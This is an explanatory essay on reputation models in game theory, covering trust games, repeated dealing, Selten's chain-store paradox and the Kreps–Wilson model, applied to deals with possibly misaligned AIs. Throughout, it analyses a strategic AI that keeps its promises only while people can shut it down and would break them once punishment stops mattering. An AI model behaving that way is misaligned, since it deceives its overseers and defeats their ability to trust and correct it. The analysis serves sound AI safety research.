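# Reputation models with incomplete information and what counts as an endgame for a rising AI

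## Promises, repeated dealings and reputation

In game theory, a player's reputation is what others believe about what kind of player it is, a belief they revise as they watch what it does. Economists have used models of reputation since the early 1980s to explain why a shop sells sound goods to strangers or why a borrower repays a loan it could walk away from. In AI safety, the same models bear on how far people can trust an AI's record of kept promises once they can no longer shut it down or refuse to deal with it. While the AI is still weak, they can do both, which gives it good reason to keep its word.

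Some researchers want to strike such deals. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes bargains with misaligned AIs (AIs whose aims differ from those their makers intended) at a stage when a takeover attempt would probably fail. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, part of If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, considers a much larger bargain, in which people let a young AI grow into a superintelligence and the AI promises in return to spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a future that people would want. The essay advises against this bargain because the AI probably would not value promise-keeping for its own sake, and because nobody could punish it for breaking its promise once it was a superintelligence.

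### A promise made once

Take two parties. The truster decides whether to rely on a promise, and the trustee, if the truster relies on it, decides whether to keep it. Rasmusen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, gives numbers for a game of this shape, in which a seller chooses the quality of a product and a consumer chooses whether to buy. With promises in place of products they look like this:

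| | Trustee would keep the promise | Trustee would break it |
|---|---|---|
| **Truster relies** | truster 5, trustee 5 | truster −5, trustee 10 |
| **Truster refuses** | truster 0, trustee 0 | truster 0, trustee 0 |

The numbers are payoffs. A payoff measures how much a player wants an outcome, whatever the reason, so a player with purely charitable aims has payoffs too. A strategy is a plan for every situation in which the player might have to act. The truster's strategies here are to rely or to refuse, and the trustee's are to keep or break its promise if the truster relies.

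A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own. Of the four pairings in the table, the only equilibrium is for the truster to refuse and the trustee to break its word if relied on. Both then get nothing, although both would prefer the outcome that pays them 5 each. In each of the other pairings, one player would do better by switching. If the truster relies and the trustee keeps its word, the trustee could get 10 instead of 5 by breaking it. If the truster relies and the trustee breaks its word, the truster would do better by refusing. If the truster refuses a trustee that would have kept its word, the truster could get 5 by relying. The economist David Kreps made this game the standard "trust game", and Arce, in *Taking corporate culture seriously*, notes that the equilibrium prediction fits poorly with how people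 play it in experiments.

The argument assumes that the payoffs are common knowledge: both players know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end. The truster refuses because it knows what a breach is worth to the trustee. A truster who was less sure might take the chance. If it puts the probability of a kept promise at p, relying on the promise brings it 5p − 5(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above one half. In general, this trust threshold, p*, is loss / (gain + loss). *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of a used car on sale for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it runs and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer stands to gain $2,000 or lose $8,000, so the threshold is 0.8, and a salesman's assurances don't help unless they raise the buyer's confidence to that level.

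The truster could instead threaten to shut the trustee down after a breach. Suppose this would lower the trustee's payoff by 12 and the truster's by a further 2, since the truster would lose a useful partner. Then "rely, and shut down after a breach" and "keep" form a Nash equilibrium, because the trustee gets 5 by keeping the promise and 10 − 12 = −2 by breaking it. But after a breach the truster has already lost 5, and punishing would take it to −7. If it cares only about its payoff, it won't punish, and a trustee that foresees this will break the promise.

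A threat is credible only if the player who makes it would want to carry it out when the time came. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which each player's strategy is a best reply from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. This stricter requirement rules out the shutdown threat and leaves refusal as the only outcome. People dealing with an AI therefore need both an off switch and the willingness to accept the losses from using it after the harm is done.

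In *The Trust Paradox*, James (2001) sorted the remedies that economists have proposed for this kind of failure into four groups: changing what the trustee wants, writing a contract that a third party enforces, relying on an implicit social contract, and repeating the dealing. With the numbers above, an enforced contract works if the fine for a breach exceeds the extra 5 that the trustee gets from it, and if monitoring the trustee costs the truster less than 5. It also needs an enforcer with power over the trustee. There may be no such enforcer for a very capable AI, but repeated dealing can work without one.

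### Dealing again and again

Suppose the same two parties meet repeatedly, with no foreseeable last round. The truster relies on the other party until the first breach, then refuses forever. This threat to refuse is credible, unlike the threat of shutdown, because once the truster expects only breaches, relying would bring it −5 and refusing brings it 0.

Whether the threat is enough depends on how much the trustee cares about later rounds. The discount factor, ρ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to a payoff one round later. At ρ = 0.9, a payoff of 5 in the next round counts as 4.5 today, and in the round after that as 4.05. A trustee that always keeps its promises collects 5 + 5ρ + 5ρ² + …, which adds up to 5 / (1 − ρ). A trustee that breaks one gets 10 at once and nothing afterwards. Keeping is at least as good when

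5 / (1 − ρ) ≥ 10, that is, when ρ ≥ 1/2.

Rasmusen finds the same critical value for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two-sided version of the game, in which each player can cheat the other. In *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, Cabral (2005) models a seller who receives a price of 1 and has to spend e on effort for the product to work. Honesty is profitable when the discount factor exceeds e, so the more effort costs, the more the seller has to value the future. Rasmusen also gives a political example. In 1988 the Soviet Union paid off seventy-year-old tsarist debt to Switzerland to keep the Swiss authorities from blocking a new bond issue, and it is hard to see why it would have paid otherwise.

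Cooperation of this kind requires future dealings that the trustee can lose. If both sides know which round will be the last, cooperation fails in that round and therefore in every earlier one. Even without a known last round, cooperation is only one possible result. If the truster always refuses and the trustee would always break its promise, neither gains by changing, so permanent distrust is also an equilibrium. The folk theorem, a standard result on repeated games, shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain a very wide range of behaviour, and Rasmusen concludes that showing that a particular pattern can arise in equilibrium means little.

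*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) points out that the game that remains after any history is identical to the game at the start. A hundred kept promises therefore give the truster no better reason to expect the next one to be kept than it had to expect the first. The record matters only because the players have settled on a rule under which the truster refuses to deal after a breach. Most people would think they can also learn something from a long record about whoever kept the promises, but the basic repeated game doesn't capture this.

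### Two reasons for keeping a promise

A trustee may keep its word because being trusted later is worth more to it than what it could gain by breaking its word today. Or it may be disposed to keep promises, and would keep this one even if nobody would ever deal with it again. As long as future dealings are valuable, an onlooker sees the same conduct in both cases.

Cabral uses "trust" when people expect an agent to do something and "reputation" when they believe the agent to be something. Rasmusen contrasts a reputation for deciding to be good with a reputation for having been made good by Nature, the game theorist's name for chance. James sees a paradox in trust that rests on incentives. If I rely on my partner because her incentives leave her no reason to exploit me, I am no longer vulnerable to her, and without vulnerability it is doubtful that "trust" is the right word. On that view,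 someone who relies on a weak AI because it behaves well to avoid being shut down is relying on the power to shut it down, and the reliance should last as long as that power does.

Sources disagree about whether an AI might have the disposition to honour its promises. *If Anyone Builds It* treats human honour as an accident of evolution. It argues that keeping promises benefited our ancestors mainly through reputation, but those benefits lay far in the future, and a general distaste for cheating was easier for natural selection to instil than a habit of keeping promises only when reputation was at stake. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, would be unlikely to produce the same distaste. *Honorable AI*, an online essay that sketches a plan for such a deal, takes honour to be a fairly natural trait. Its argument requires only a mind that never lies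 and can commit itself to future acts. If such a mind is offered a good bargain and asked whether it will do its part, it cannot falsely answer yes, and truthfully answering no would lose it a bargain it wants. It therefore commits itself, answers yes and later does its part.

Neither side has measurements. The evolutionary story plausibly explains where human honour came from, but it does not rule out other routes to the same trait. *Honorable AI* estimates how common honour might be by imagining creatures that evolved on other planets, and nobody knows how far that estimate applies to trained networks. The essay also concedes that most people alive today would probably fail its standard, and that dishonourable AIs would answer yes too. Both works therefore face the problem of telling honourable AIs from dishonourable ones.

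### Doubt about the trustee

Game theory handles this obstacle with types. A player's type is the private fact about it that others cannot observe, here its motives. A committed type keeps its promises whatever it would gain by a breach. A strategic type keeps a promise only when that serves its own payoff over the rest of the game. The prior, π, is the probability that the truster gives to the committed type before play begins, and Bayes' rule is the formula for revising that probability in the light of what the trustee does. After a kept promise it becomes

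π / (π + (1 − π)q),

where q is the probability that a strategic type would have kept the promise as well.

Suppose that π is 0.2 and q is one half. One kept promise raises the belief that the trustee is committed from 0.2 to 1/3, a second raises it to 1/2 and a third to 2/3. A single breach lowers it to zero, because a committed type never breaks its word. Now suppose one dealing remains, in which a strategic type would certainly cheat. The chance that the promise is kept then equals the chance that the trustee is committed, so with a threshold of one half the truster should refuse after one kept promise and rely after three.

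If q is 1, however, both types act alike, which game theorists call pooling. The formula then returns the prior unchanged, so the belief stays at 0.2 even after a thousand kept promises. Kept promises are informative to the extent that a strategic type would have been tempted to break them. A weak AI that expects people to shut it down for any breach may be a case of pooling, since it would keep its word whichever type it was. If it could later break promises without a loss that mattered to it, the truster would have to rely on the prior alone.

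Pooling also weakens the incentive to be honest after such a point. *Can’t we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that because people cannot tell future betrayers from future dealkeepers, they treat both alike, and an AI with inhumane aims gains nothing by being a dealkeeper. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* discusses the reverse problem, in which people are the trustees and find it hard to make credible promises to AIs, but considers it more tractable than earlier writers did.

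Reputation models combine the two reasons for keeping a promise. They study how far the value of being trusted later will make a strategic type behave well when others are unsure whether it is disposed to behave well anyway. In Cabral's simplest case, a seller trades for two rounds and chooses, at a cost, how likely the product is to work. If buyers know that the seller is strategic, they expect no effort in round two whatever happened in round one, so effort in round one earns nothing and the seller makes none. If buyers instead give some probability to a good type whose products always work, a failure in round one exposes the strategic seller, and the price in round two drops to zero. A success improves the buyers' opinion, and they pay more. The strategic seller therefore makes an effort in round one but not in round two. Its effort in round one is greater when buyers start with a higher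 probability of the good type, because it then has more to lose.

Even a very small prior probability that a player is the committed type can have a large effect if the player is patient. Mailath and Samuelson describe a firm that exerts high effort in every period before customers who expect low effort. Each surprise raises the customers' belief that the firm is the committed type by a definite amount, so they start to treat it as reliable after a limited number of surprises. These customers see the firm's effort whichever product they buy. In the promise game, by contrast, a truster who refuses learns nothing, so a trustee with too low a prior may never get the chance to prove itself.

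Reputation also depends on which types people consider possible. Cabral replaces the good type with a hopeless one, whose products never work. A single success then proves that the seller is strategic. Buyers expect no effort from it afterwards and pay nothing, so the seller makes no effort in any round. Applied to an AI, the model implies that doubts about its competence would give it no reason to keep its word. For reputation to give it a reason, people have to think it possible that the AI would keep its promises whatever its incentives.

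## Why a known last round undoes cooperation: Selten's chain-store paradox

In *The Chain Store Paradox*, the game theorist Reinhard Selten (1974) devised the standard example of a reputation that looks well worth having but that, in theory, nobody can build. His example is a chain store that wants to be known for starting price wars. Selten warns readers not to take the store for a model of a real business. He wanted a simple game in which well-informed people would probably not do what game theory recommends. A reputation for fighting works like a reputation for honesty, because in both cases a player gives something up today so that others will treat it differently later.

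### Twenty towns

A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and each town has one potential competitor. The competitors take their turns in a fixed order, from town 1 to town 20, and each decides whether to open a shop or put its money elsewhere. If a competitor enters, the store either cooperates, which means sharing the market peacefully, or fights a price war. Everyone sees each decision before the next competitor's turn. The players cannot make binding agreements, and the store cares about the sum of its profits from all 20 towns. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, gives Selten's payoffs for each town:

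| | Competitor gets | Chain store gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Competitor stays out** | 1 | 5 |
| **Competitor enters, store cooperates** | 2 | 2 |
| **Competitor enters, store fights** | 0 | 0 |

A fight costs the store 2 in the town where it happens. Each later competitor that stays out as a result brings the store 5 instead of 2, so a fight pays for itself if it deters one competitor. A competitor gains 1 by entering if the store cooperates and loses 1 if the store fights, so it should enter only if it thinks the store is more likely to cooperate than to fight.

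Backward induction solves a game by settling the last move first and reasoning back to the first. In town 20 the store has no later competitor to deter. It gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by fighting, so it cooperates, and competitor 20, foreseeing this, enters. In town 19 the only reason to fight would be to deter competitor 20, who will enter anyway. So the store cooperates there too, and competitor 19 enters. The same reasoning applies to town 18 and every town before it. All 20 competitors enter, the store never fights, and it earns a total of 40.

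Deterrence fails in the last town and therefore in all the others, a process called unraveling. The game also has a Nash equilibrium in which the store threatens to fight every entrant and all the competitors stay out. This equilibrium is not subgame-perfect, because a store facing an entrant in town 20 would not want to carry out the threat.

### Why Selten would have fought anyway

Selten called this reasoning the induction theory and contrasted it with a deterrence theory. A store that follows the deterrence theory fights early entrants and stops fighting only near the end, say in the last three towns. If the first 17 competitors stay out, it makes 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if it had to fight ten of those 17, it would make 41, more than the 40 it would make under the induction theory.

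The induction argument still applies. If competitors know that the store will cooperate in the last three towns, a fight in town 17 would not deter the competitors there. The store then has no reason to fight in town 17, so town 16 becomes the last town where a fight might make sense, and the argument continues back to town 1 as before.

Selten accepted the logic of the induction but said he would follow the deterrence theory if he were in the store's position. *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox* (Kaneko and Ishikawa, 2023) quotes his impression that mathematically trained people see that the induction is valid "but they refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior".

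To explain the refusal, he proposed that people make decisions at three levels. At the routine level, they do what has worked in similar situations before. *Chainstore paradox*, Wikipedia's article on the game, quotes him as calling the criteria of similarity "crude and sometimes inadequate". At the level of imagination, people mentally simulate how events would unfold after each choice. At the level of reasoning, they make their assumptions explicit and work out the consequences, as in backward induction. The levels can produce different answers, and people don't always choose the reasoned one. Someone playing the store can easily picture competitor 8, after seven price wars, deciding to leave the town alone. That picture may persuade the player more than a long chain of inferences when many towns remain, but when only one or two remain, the chain is short and hard to resist.

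The three levels explain how a person can accept the induction and not act on it, but they don't show that acting on it would be a mistake. They are also a theory of limited reasoners, as is Kaneko and Ishikawa's formal model. Players in that model can compare payoffs only roughly, and they carry on as before when a comparison is too fine for them. A long game tends to continue almost to its end if at least one player compares payoffs poorly, but if both compare them well enough, they follow backward induction exactly. This is a result about a model, but it gives some reason to be cautious about relying on people's good habits when the other party reasons better than they do.

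### The same argument applied to promises

Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma unravels in the same way. Suppose two players play ten rounds. In each round, both get 5 if they cooperate and nothing if they cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 10 and the other loses 5. In round ten, each does better by cheating whatever the other does. Since both will cheat in round ten whatever happened before, cooperating in round nine earns nothing later, so both cheat then as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both players end with nothing, although cooperating throughout would have earned each of them 50.

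Threats play a smaller part in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma than in the chain-store game. Deterrence is at least a Nash equilibrium of the chain-store game, but in every Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma both players cheat in every round. Selten thought people might still cooperate because they come to value cooperation for its own sake as they play. He found this kind of explanation less satisfactory for the chain-store game.

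Suppose the promise game from the previous section is played for 20 rounds. The trustee would break its promise in round 20, so the truster refuses to rely on it then. The trustee therefore has no later trust to protect in round 19 and would break its promise there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the truster refuses from the first round and the trustee never gets the chance to keep or break a promise. If people and an AI both knew the date after which the AI could safely break its word, the argument would count against their first deal as well as their last.

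### What the argument assumes

Backward induction needs a last round to start from. Without one, the threat to stop dealing after a breach can keep a patient trustee honest. Rosenthal doubted that the existence of a last round should matter so much, since a firm early in a very long contest would presumably behave much as it would in an endless one.

The date of the last round also has to be common knowledge. Suppose everyone knows there are 20 towns, but competitor 20 suspects that the store expects a 21st. Competitor 20 then can't be sure that the store sees nothing to gain from a fight in town 20. If a fight in town 19 would strengthen that suspicion, the store may have a reason to fight there. Endings that are random or that nobody can date need separate models.

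The paradox also requires payoffs to be common knowledge. If the competitors think the store might enjoy price wars, each fight gives them some evidence that it does. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, notes that a small doubt of this kind removes the paradox. The reputation models of Kreps and Wilson and of Milgrom and Roberts assume such doubts.

Trockel wanted to rescue deterrence without them. In his version of the game, the store chooses its response before it knows whether the competitor has entered. If the competitor stays out, an order to fight does not lower the store's payoff, so fighting and staying out become a second equilibrium of the single round, alongside entry and peace. Later competitors can then use the record of past fights to judge which equilibrium to expect. Trockel considers his version an equally correct model of Selten's story. That is doubtful,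 because in the story the store sees the entrant before it responds, and it then gets 2 from peace and nothing from war. His result does show that the store would benefit greatly from being able to give an order it could not withdraw.

Finally, the players have to be sure of one another's rationality. Balkenborg and Winter (1997), in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, showed that it is enough for each player to know that those who move after it will act rationally and will know the same about those who move after them. Players need not know whether those who moved earlier were rational. The paper also proved that no weaker condition on rationality guarantees the backward-induction result across all games with the same order of moves. The chain of knowledge has to be as long as the game, and the chain-store game can have 40 moves, so competitor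 1 has to be sure of a statement about what others know that is nearly 40 layers deep.

The players must also stay sure after events that the induction rules out. Under Kaneko and Ishikawa's postulates for backward induction, players look only at future payoffs and ignore how the game reached its current point.

### Rationality after a surprise

Trockel imagines that the first seven competitors trust the induction and enter, and that the store fights all seven. The remaining 13 towns form a shorter version of the original game, so by the induction a rational store will cooperate and competitor 8 should enter. But the first seven competitors relied on the same reasoning. Suppose instead that competitors 8 through 16 stay out for fear of a fight. The store then makes 45 in those nine towns, which is already more than the 40 it would have made by cooperating in all 20. Fighting from town 1 can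 therefore be profitable, despite the induction, if the store's record deters later competitors.

One defence is to treat each fight as a slip. *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games* attributes to Selten the idea that perfectly rational players depart from rational play only through "trembles". A slip in town 7 then gives competitor 8 no reason to expect another in town 8. But if the store slips independently once in a hundred times, the chance of seven slips in a row is one in 100 trillion. To keep believing the fights were slips, competitor 8 would have to find every other explanation even less likely, including that the store is fighting on purpose.

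Rosenthal invented a simpler game, now called the centipede, to bring out the difficulty. Two players take turns, and each can stop the game or let it continue. In Kaneko and Ishikawa's version with 100 moves, both players get 2 if player 1 stops at once and 202 if neither ever stops. At move 100, player 2 would get 203 by stopping, so it would stop and leave player 1 with 197. Player 1 would therefore do better to stop at move 99 and get 198. At every move, stopping is slightly better than letting the other player stop next. By backward induction, player 1 should stop at the first move, so the players get 2 each instead of 202.

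If player 1 continues instead, player 2 knows that player 1 is not following the induction, and player 1 can anticipate this. Player 1 then gets 1 if player 2 stops at once, but if player 2 also continues, player 1 can stop on its next turn and get 6. Stopping now for 2 is the right choice if player 1 is certain that player 2 will stop, but fairly modest doubt can reverse this, because continuing is better if player 1 thinks there is more than one chance in five that player 2 will continue.

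Rosenthal proposed treating other people's future moves like chance events, by giving them probabilities. He said others might depart from the induction because they make a mistake, decide that working through the whole game is not worth the effort, face true payoffs that are uncertain in ways too complicated to model, or have a different view of what is rational. He also asked people to imagine that they could take a sure sum or leave the decision to an anonymous, very sensible stranger, who would choose between a million dollars for them with one dollar for himself and nothing for either. Most of them would have settled for a sure sum below a million, even though the stranger would do better by choosing the million.

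Small doubts of this kind can grow as the reasoning moves backward. Rosenthal supposed that a player makes the better of two choices with probability 0.5 plus 0.4 times the difference in payoff, up to a maximum of 1. In his own, shorter centipede game, the probability of stopping is then 0.9 at the last move, 0.78 at the move before and about 0.64 at the one before that. Near the start, players continue with certainty. If competitors in the chain-store game form their expectations in a similar way, most of them stay out. Rosenthal admitted that his method does not explain in general where the probabilities should come from. The example shows that the result of backward induction is fragile, but whether deterrence replaces it depends on what people actually believe.

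Ken Binmore, a British economist who has criticised backward induction since 1987, objects to its logic more directly. In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, he argues that a rational player follows the induction because of what it believes would happen if it departed. But departing would be irrational, and the other players would be foolish to ignore that evidence of irrationality when choosing their response. A theory of rational play therefore needs an account of how people respond to irrational play. A version of this objection is older, and *King of the Hill* (2016) credits the essential point to Luce and Raiffa's 1957 textbook. Binmore also points to an equilibrium of a three-move centipede in which player 2 would continue one time in three. Player 1 then does equally well by stopping or continuing, so continuing would not be irrational.

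In a related result, *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games* (Reny, 1995) shows that in some games the players cannot keep believing in one another's rationality through every possible course of play, because some moves would destroy that belief. A player can then have good reason to depart from backward induction even if everyone believed in everyone's rationality at the start.

The objection also applies to the prisoner's dilemma. If one player cooperates in round one, contrary to the induction, its partner may conclude that the player returns cooperation for cooperation, and may cooperate for a while to benefit. A rational player might therefore want to give that impression. Pettit and Sugden (1989), in *The Backward Induction Paradox*, questioned the assumption that players who start out believing in each other's rationality will still do so later, whatever happens in between. *Decision-making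 and the backward induction argument* (1999) tries to avoid this assumption by requiring only that the players do not believe they will be irrational later. It concludes that two initially rational players would decide to cheat throughout. But the argument relies on presumptions that the players can revoke, so it seems to leave a surprised partner free to reconsider.

Robert Aumann provided the main defence. In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), he proved that if the players' rationality is common knowledge at the start of play, they follow the backward-induction path. Knowledge here means absolute certainty, and rationality covers what a player would do at every point in the game, including points the player knows play will never reach. Critics replied that if player 1 continued in the centipede, the players' rationality would no longer be common knowledge,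 and the argument for stopping would lose its basis.

Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, rejects this reply and offers a proof that avoids the issue. It assumes only that players choose rationally at points that play actually reaches. Suppose move 50 is the last that play could reach. Player 2 would stop there and leave player 1 with 97. But player 1 would know this at move 49 and could stop with 98, so play would not reach move 50. The same argument applies to every move after the first.

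This reasoning also works for promises with a known last round. In the latest round in which the truster might still rely on the trustee, the trustee would have no later dealings to protect and would break its promise, so the truster would not rely on it then either. But the shorter proof does not work for the chain store. If all 20 competitors stay out because they expect price wars, the store never has to respond to anyone, and nobody makes an irrational choice at any point the game reaches. Ruling this out requires an assumption about how the store would respond to an entrant that never comes, and the critics' objection applies again to that assumption.

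Most of the remaining dispute is about what such theorems mean. Binmore accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but he sees little significance in a theorem that does not cover what players would do after a departure. In *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011), a critic of Aumann accepts his claim if "knowledge" is suitably reinterpreted. Baltag, Smets and Zvesper (2009), in *Keep "hoping" for rationality*, propose a solution in which players keep hoping for rational play after each surprise. This attitude is coherent, but competitor 8 would need some reason to adopt it after seven price wars.

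According to Balkenborg and Winter, Aumann himself pointed out that a small lack of common knowledge of rationality can lead to outcomes very different from those of backward induction. Real parties will rarely be certain of one another's rationality through 40 layers of reasoning. But near a known last round the induction needs only a few layers, so doubts about other people's reasoning protect cooperation much less there than at the start of a long game.

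## Reputation when motives are uncertain: the Kreps–Wilson model

Doubts about other people's reasoning can resolve the chain-store paradox, but Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, used doubts about motives instead. Everyone in their model reasons perfectly and knows which round is the last, but the competitors are not quite sure that the store dislikes price wars. In a long game, even a very small doubt of this kind deters nearly all of them from entering the market. Kreps and Wilson credit Rosenthal with the idea that doubt about payoffs would remove the paradox, although he had lost hope of solving a realistic model of it.

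### The game

Kreps and Wilson call the store the monopolist and its competitors the entrants. The monopolist meets N entrants one after another, and each entrant sees everything that happened before its turn. The stages count down, so stage N comes first and stage 1 last. The payoffs in each stage are:

| | Entrant | Weak monopolist | Strong monopolist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Entrant stays out** | 0 | a | a |
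| **Entrant enters, monopolist acquiesces** | b | 0 | −1 |
| **Entrant enters, monopolist fights** | b − 1 | −1 | 0 |

Here a is greater than 1 and b is between 0 and 1. The weak monopolist is the strategic type and has the same motives as Selten's store. The strong monopolist prefers fighting to sharing the market, perhaps because its costs are unusual or it enjoys being tough. It always fights, so it acts as the committed type. The monopolist knows which type it is. The entrants start with a prior probability π that it is strong (Kreps and Wilson write this as δ).

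If an entrant comes in, it gets b if the monopolist acquiesces and b − 1 if the monopolist fights, so it should enter if it thinks the chance of a fight is below b. The monopolist gains a from keeping one entrant out, measured in units of its loss from one fight. Selten's payoffs fit this scheme after rescaling. His competitors gained 1 if the store acquiesced and lost 1 if it fought, so b is 1/2. The store lost 2 by fighting and gained 3 for each competitor that stayed away, so a is 3/2.

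### Sequential equilibrium

Subgame perfection is not enough here, because an entrant cannot see the monopolist's type and so does not know which point the game has reached. Its best move depends on what it believes about that type. The solution concept Kreps and Wilson proposed in *Sequential Equilibria* (1982) therefore makes beliefs part of the solution.

A sequential equilibrium specifies a strategy for each player and, for every situation in which a player might have to move, that player's belief about what has happened so far. This includes situations that would never arise if everyone followed the strategies. Each strategy must be optimal for the rest of the game, given the player's beliefs and the other players' strategies. The beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. The rule does not apply after a move that had no chance of happening, so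 the modeller has some freedom in choosing beliefs there.

The only belief that matters in the chain-store game is p, the current probability that the monopolist is strong. At the start, p equals π.

### Working back from the last stage

Since a strong monopolist always fights, a monopolist that acquiesces even once proves itself weak. Selten's argument then applies to the remaining stages, so every later entrant enters and the monopolist gets nothing more. The remaining question is how a weak monopolist responds to entry if it has never acquiesced.

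In stage 1 the weak monopolist acquiesces, because there are no later entrants to deter. The chance of a fight is then p, so entrant 1 enters if p is below b and stays out if p is above b.

Fighting in stage 2 lowers the weak monopolist's payoff by 1 but brings a later payoff of a if entrant 1 then stays out. If p is above b, the weak monopolist fights for certain. Entrant 1 learns nothing from the fight but already has enough doubt to stay out, whereas it would enter if the monopolist acquiesced.

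Now suppose p is below b. If the weak monopolist were certain to fight, a fight would leave the belief at p, entrant 1 would enter anyway, and the fight would have been wasted. If it were certain to acquiesce, only a strong monopolist would ever fight. A fight would then convince entrant 1 completely, and the weak monopolist could gain a at a cost of 1. Neither can be an equilibrium, so the weak monopolist must randomise. For that to be worthwhile, entrant 1 must itself be indifferent after a fight, which means that the fight has to raise the belief to exactly b. If q is the probability that a weak monopolist fights, Bayes' rule gives

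p / (p + (1 − p)q) = b, so q = p(1 − b) / ((1 − p)b).

Entrant 1 then stays out with probability 1/a. The weak monopolist expects −1 + a × (1/a) = 0 from fighting, the same as from acquiescing, so it is willing to randomise.

Entrant 2's decision depends on the chance of a fight from either type, which is p + (1 − p)q. With the value of q above, this equals p/b. Entrant 2 enters if p/b is less than b, that is, if p is less than b².

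The same steps work for every earlier stage. In stage n, a weak monopolist fights for certain if p is at least bⁿ⁻¹, the cutoff of the next entrant. If p is lower, it fights with probability

q = p(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) / ((1 − p)bⁿ⁻¹),

and a fight raises the belief to bⁿ⁻¹. The overall chance of a fight is then p/bⁿ⁻¹, so entrant n enters if p is below bⁿ and stays out if p is above it.

Because b is less than 1, the cutoff bⁿ is tiny when many stages remain, and even a small prior exceeds it. Let k be the smallest n for which bⁿ is less than π. With more than k stages left, a weak monopolist would certainly fight, so nobody enters. In the last k stages, it would no longer be certain to fight. These stages are the endgame, when future dealings are no longer worth enough to guarantee good behaviour (here, fighting) from the strategic type. The endgame's length depends only on π and b, so a game of 20,000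 stages has the same endgame as a game of 20. The value of deterrence, a, affects only how often an indifferent entrant stays out.

Bayes' rule limits the length of the endgame, however long the whole game is. A potential entrant enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most b. If the monopolist then fights, the belief that it is strong rises by a factor of at least 1/b. When b is one half, each such fight at least doubles the belief. A prior of 1/10 could double three times, to 1/5, 2/5 and 4/5, but not a fourth time, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

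### A prior of one in ten

Kreps and Wilson work through the case π = 1/10 and b = 1/2. The first power of 1/2 below 1/10 is the fourth, 1/16, so the endgame covers the last four stages. The table follows a monopolist that fights every entry.

| Stage | Belief before the stage | Chance that a weak monopolist would fight | Overall chance of a fight | Entrant's choice | Belief after a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
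| **5 and earlier** | 1/10 | 1 | 1 | stays out | 1/10 |
| **4** | 1/10 | 7/9 | 4/5 | stays out | 1/8 |
| **3** | 1/10 | 1/3 | 2/5 | enters | 1/4 |
| **2** | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | indifferent | 1/2 |
| **1** | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | indifferent | – |

In stage 4 a weak monopolist might acquiesce, but the overall chance of a fight is 4/5. An entrant stays out when that chance is above 1/2, so entrant 4 stays out and the belief that the monopolist is strong remains at 1/10. In stage 3 the chance of a fight is only 2/5, so entrant 3 enters. A weak monopolist then acquiesces with probability 2/3, in which case entrants 2 and 1 also enter. If the monopolist fights, the belief rises to 1/4 and entrant 2 is indifferent. If entrant 2 stays out, the monopolist has no chance to improve its reputation, so the belief stays at 1/4. That is below the 1/2 needed to deter entry in the last stage, so entrant 1 enters.

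With these numbers, the first 17 competitors in Selten's 20 towns stay out. In the last three towns, a weak store does no better by fighting than by acquiescing, so its expected profit there is 2 per town in Selten's units. Its expected total is 91, the same as Selten calculated for his deterrence theory. With a one-in-ten doubt about the store's motives, perfectly rational players behave nearly as that theory describes.

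Nobody learns anything about the monopolist in those 17 stages, because no entrant tests it. If one did, both types would fight in all but the last of those stages (pooling). The belief at the start of stage 3 is therefore still 1/10. Even after a long peaceful record, there can still be a 90% chance that the monopolist will soon have reason to give in.

A much smaller prior makes little difference to the length of the endgame. If the entrants see one chance in a thousand that the monopolist is strong, the endgame lasts ten stages, because one half multiplied by itself ten times is 1/1,024. Halving the prior adds about one stage, so a prior of one in a million gives an endgame of 20 stages. The entrants' tolerance for risk matters more. If b is 0.9, so that they would enter unless a fight was very likely, the endgame lasts 22 stages with a prior of 1/10 and 66 with a prior of 1/1,000.

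### When the effect fails

If the prior π is zero, the model becomes Selten's game and every entrant enters. Kreps and Wilson point out that the change is abrupt in the limit. As the game gets longer, a weak monopolist's average payoff per stage approaches a for any positive prior, but it is 0 when the prior is zero. In a game of fixed length, the change is gradual. With 20 stages and b at one half, a prior below about one in a million is too small to deter even the first entrant.

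Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that reputation can still work when every entrant knows that the monopolist is weak, provided each is unsure whether the other entrants know it. An entrant may then expect the monopolist to fight to preserve its reputation with the others. The effect disappears entirely only if the monopolist's weakness is common knowledge, which Kreps and Wilson consider a very strong assumption about real life.

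Impatience can also destroy it. So far the monopolist has counted all stages equally. Suppose instead that it discounts each later stage by a factor ρ. The most that a fight could ever achieve is to keep out every later entrant, which in an endless game would be worth

aρ + aρ² + aρ³ + … = aρ / (1 − ρ).

This exceeds the loss from fighting, 1, only if ρ is greater than 1/(a + 1). Below that value, a weak monopolist gives in to the first entrant however long the game is, and entrants stay out only if their belief already exceeds b. If ρ is above 1/a, the gain from keeping out just the next entrant would exceed the loss from fighting, and the equilibrium is the same as before except for the probabilities with which indifferent entrants stay out. Between the two values, entrants still stay out when the end is far enough away, but play near the end is more complicated. With Selten's payoffs,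 1/(a + 1) is 0.4 and 1/a is about 0.67.

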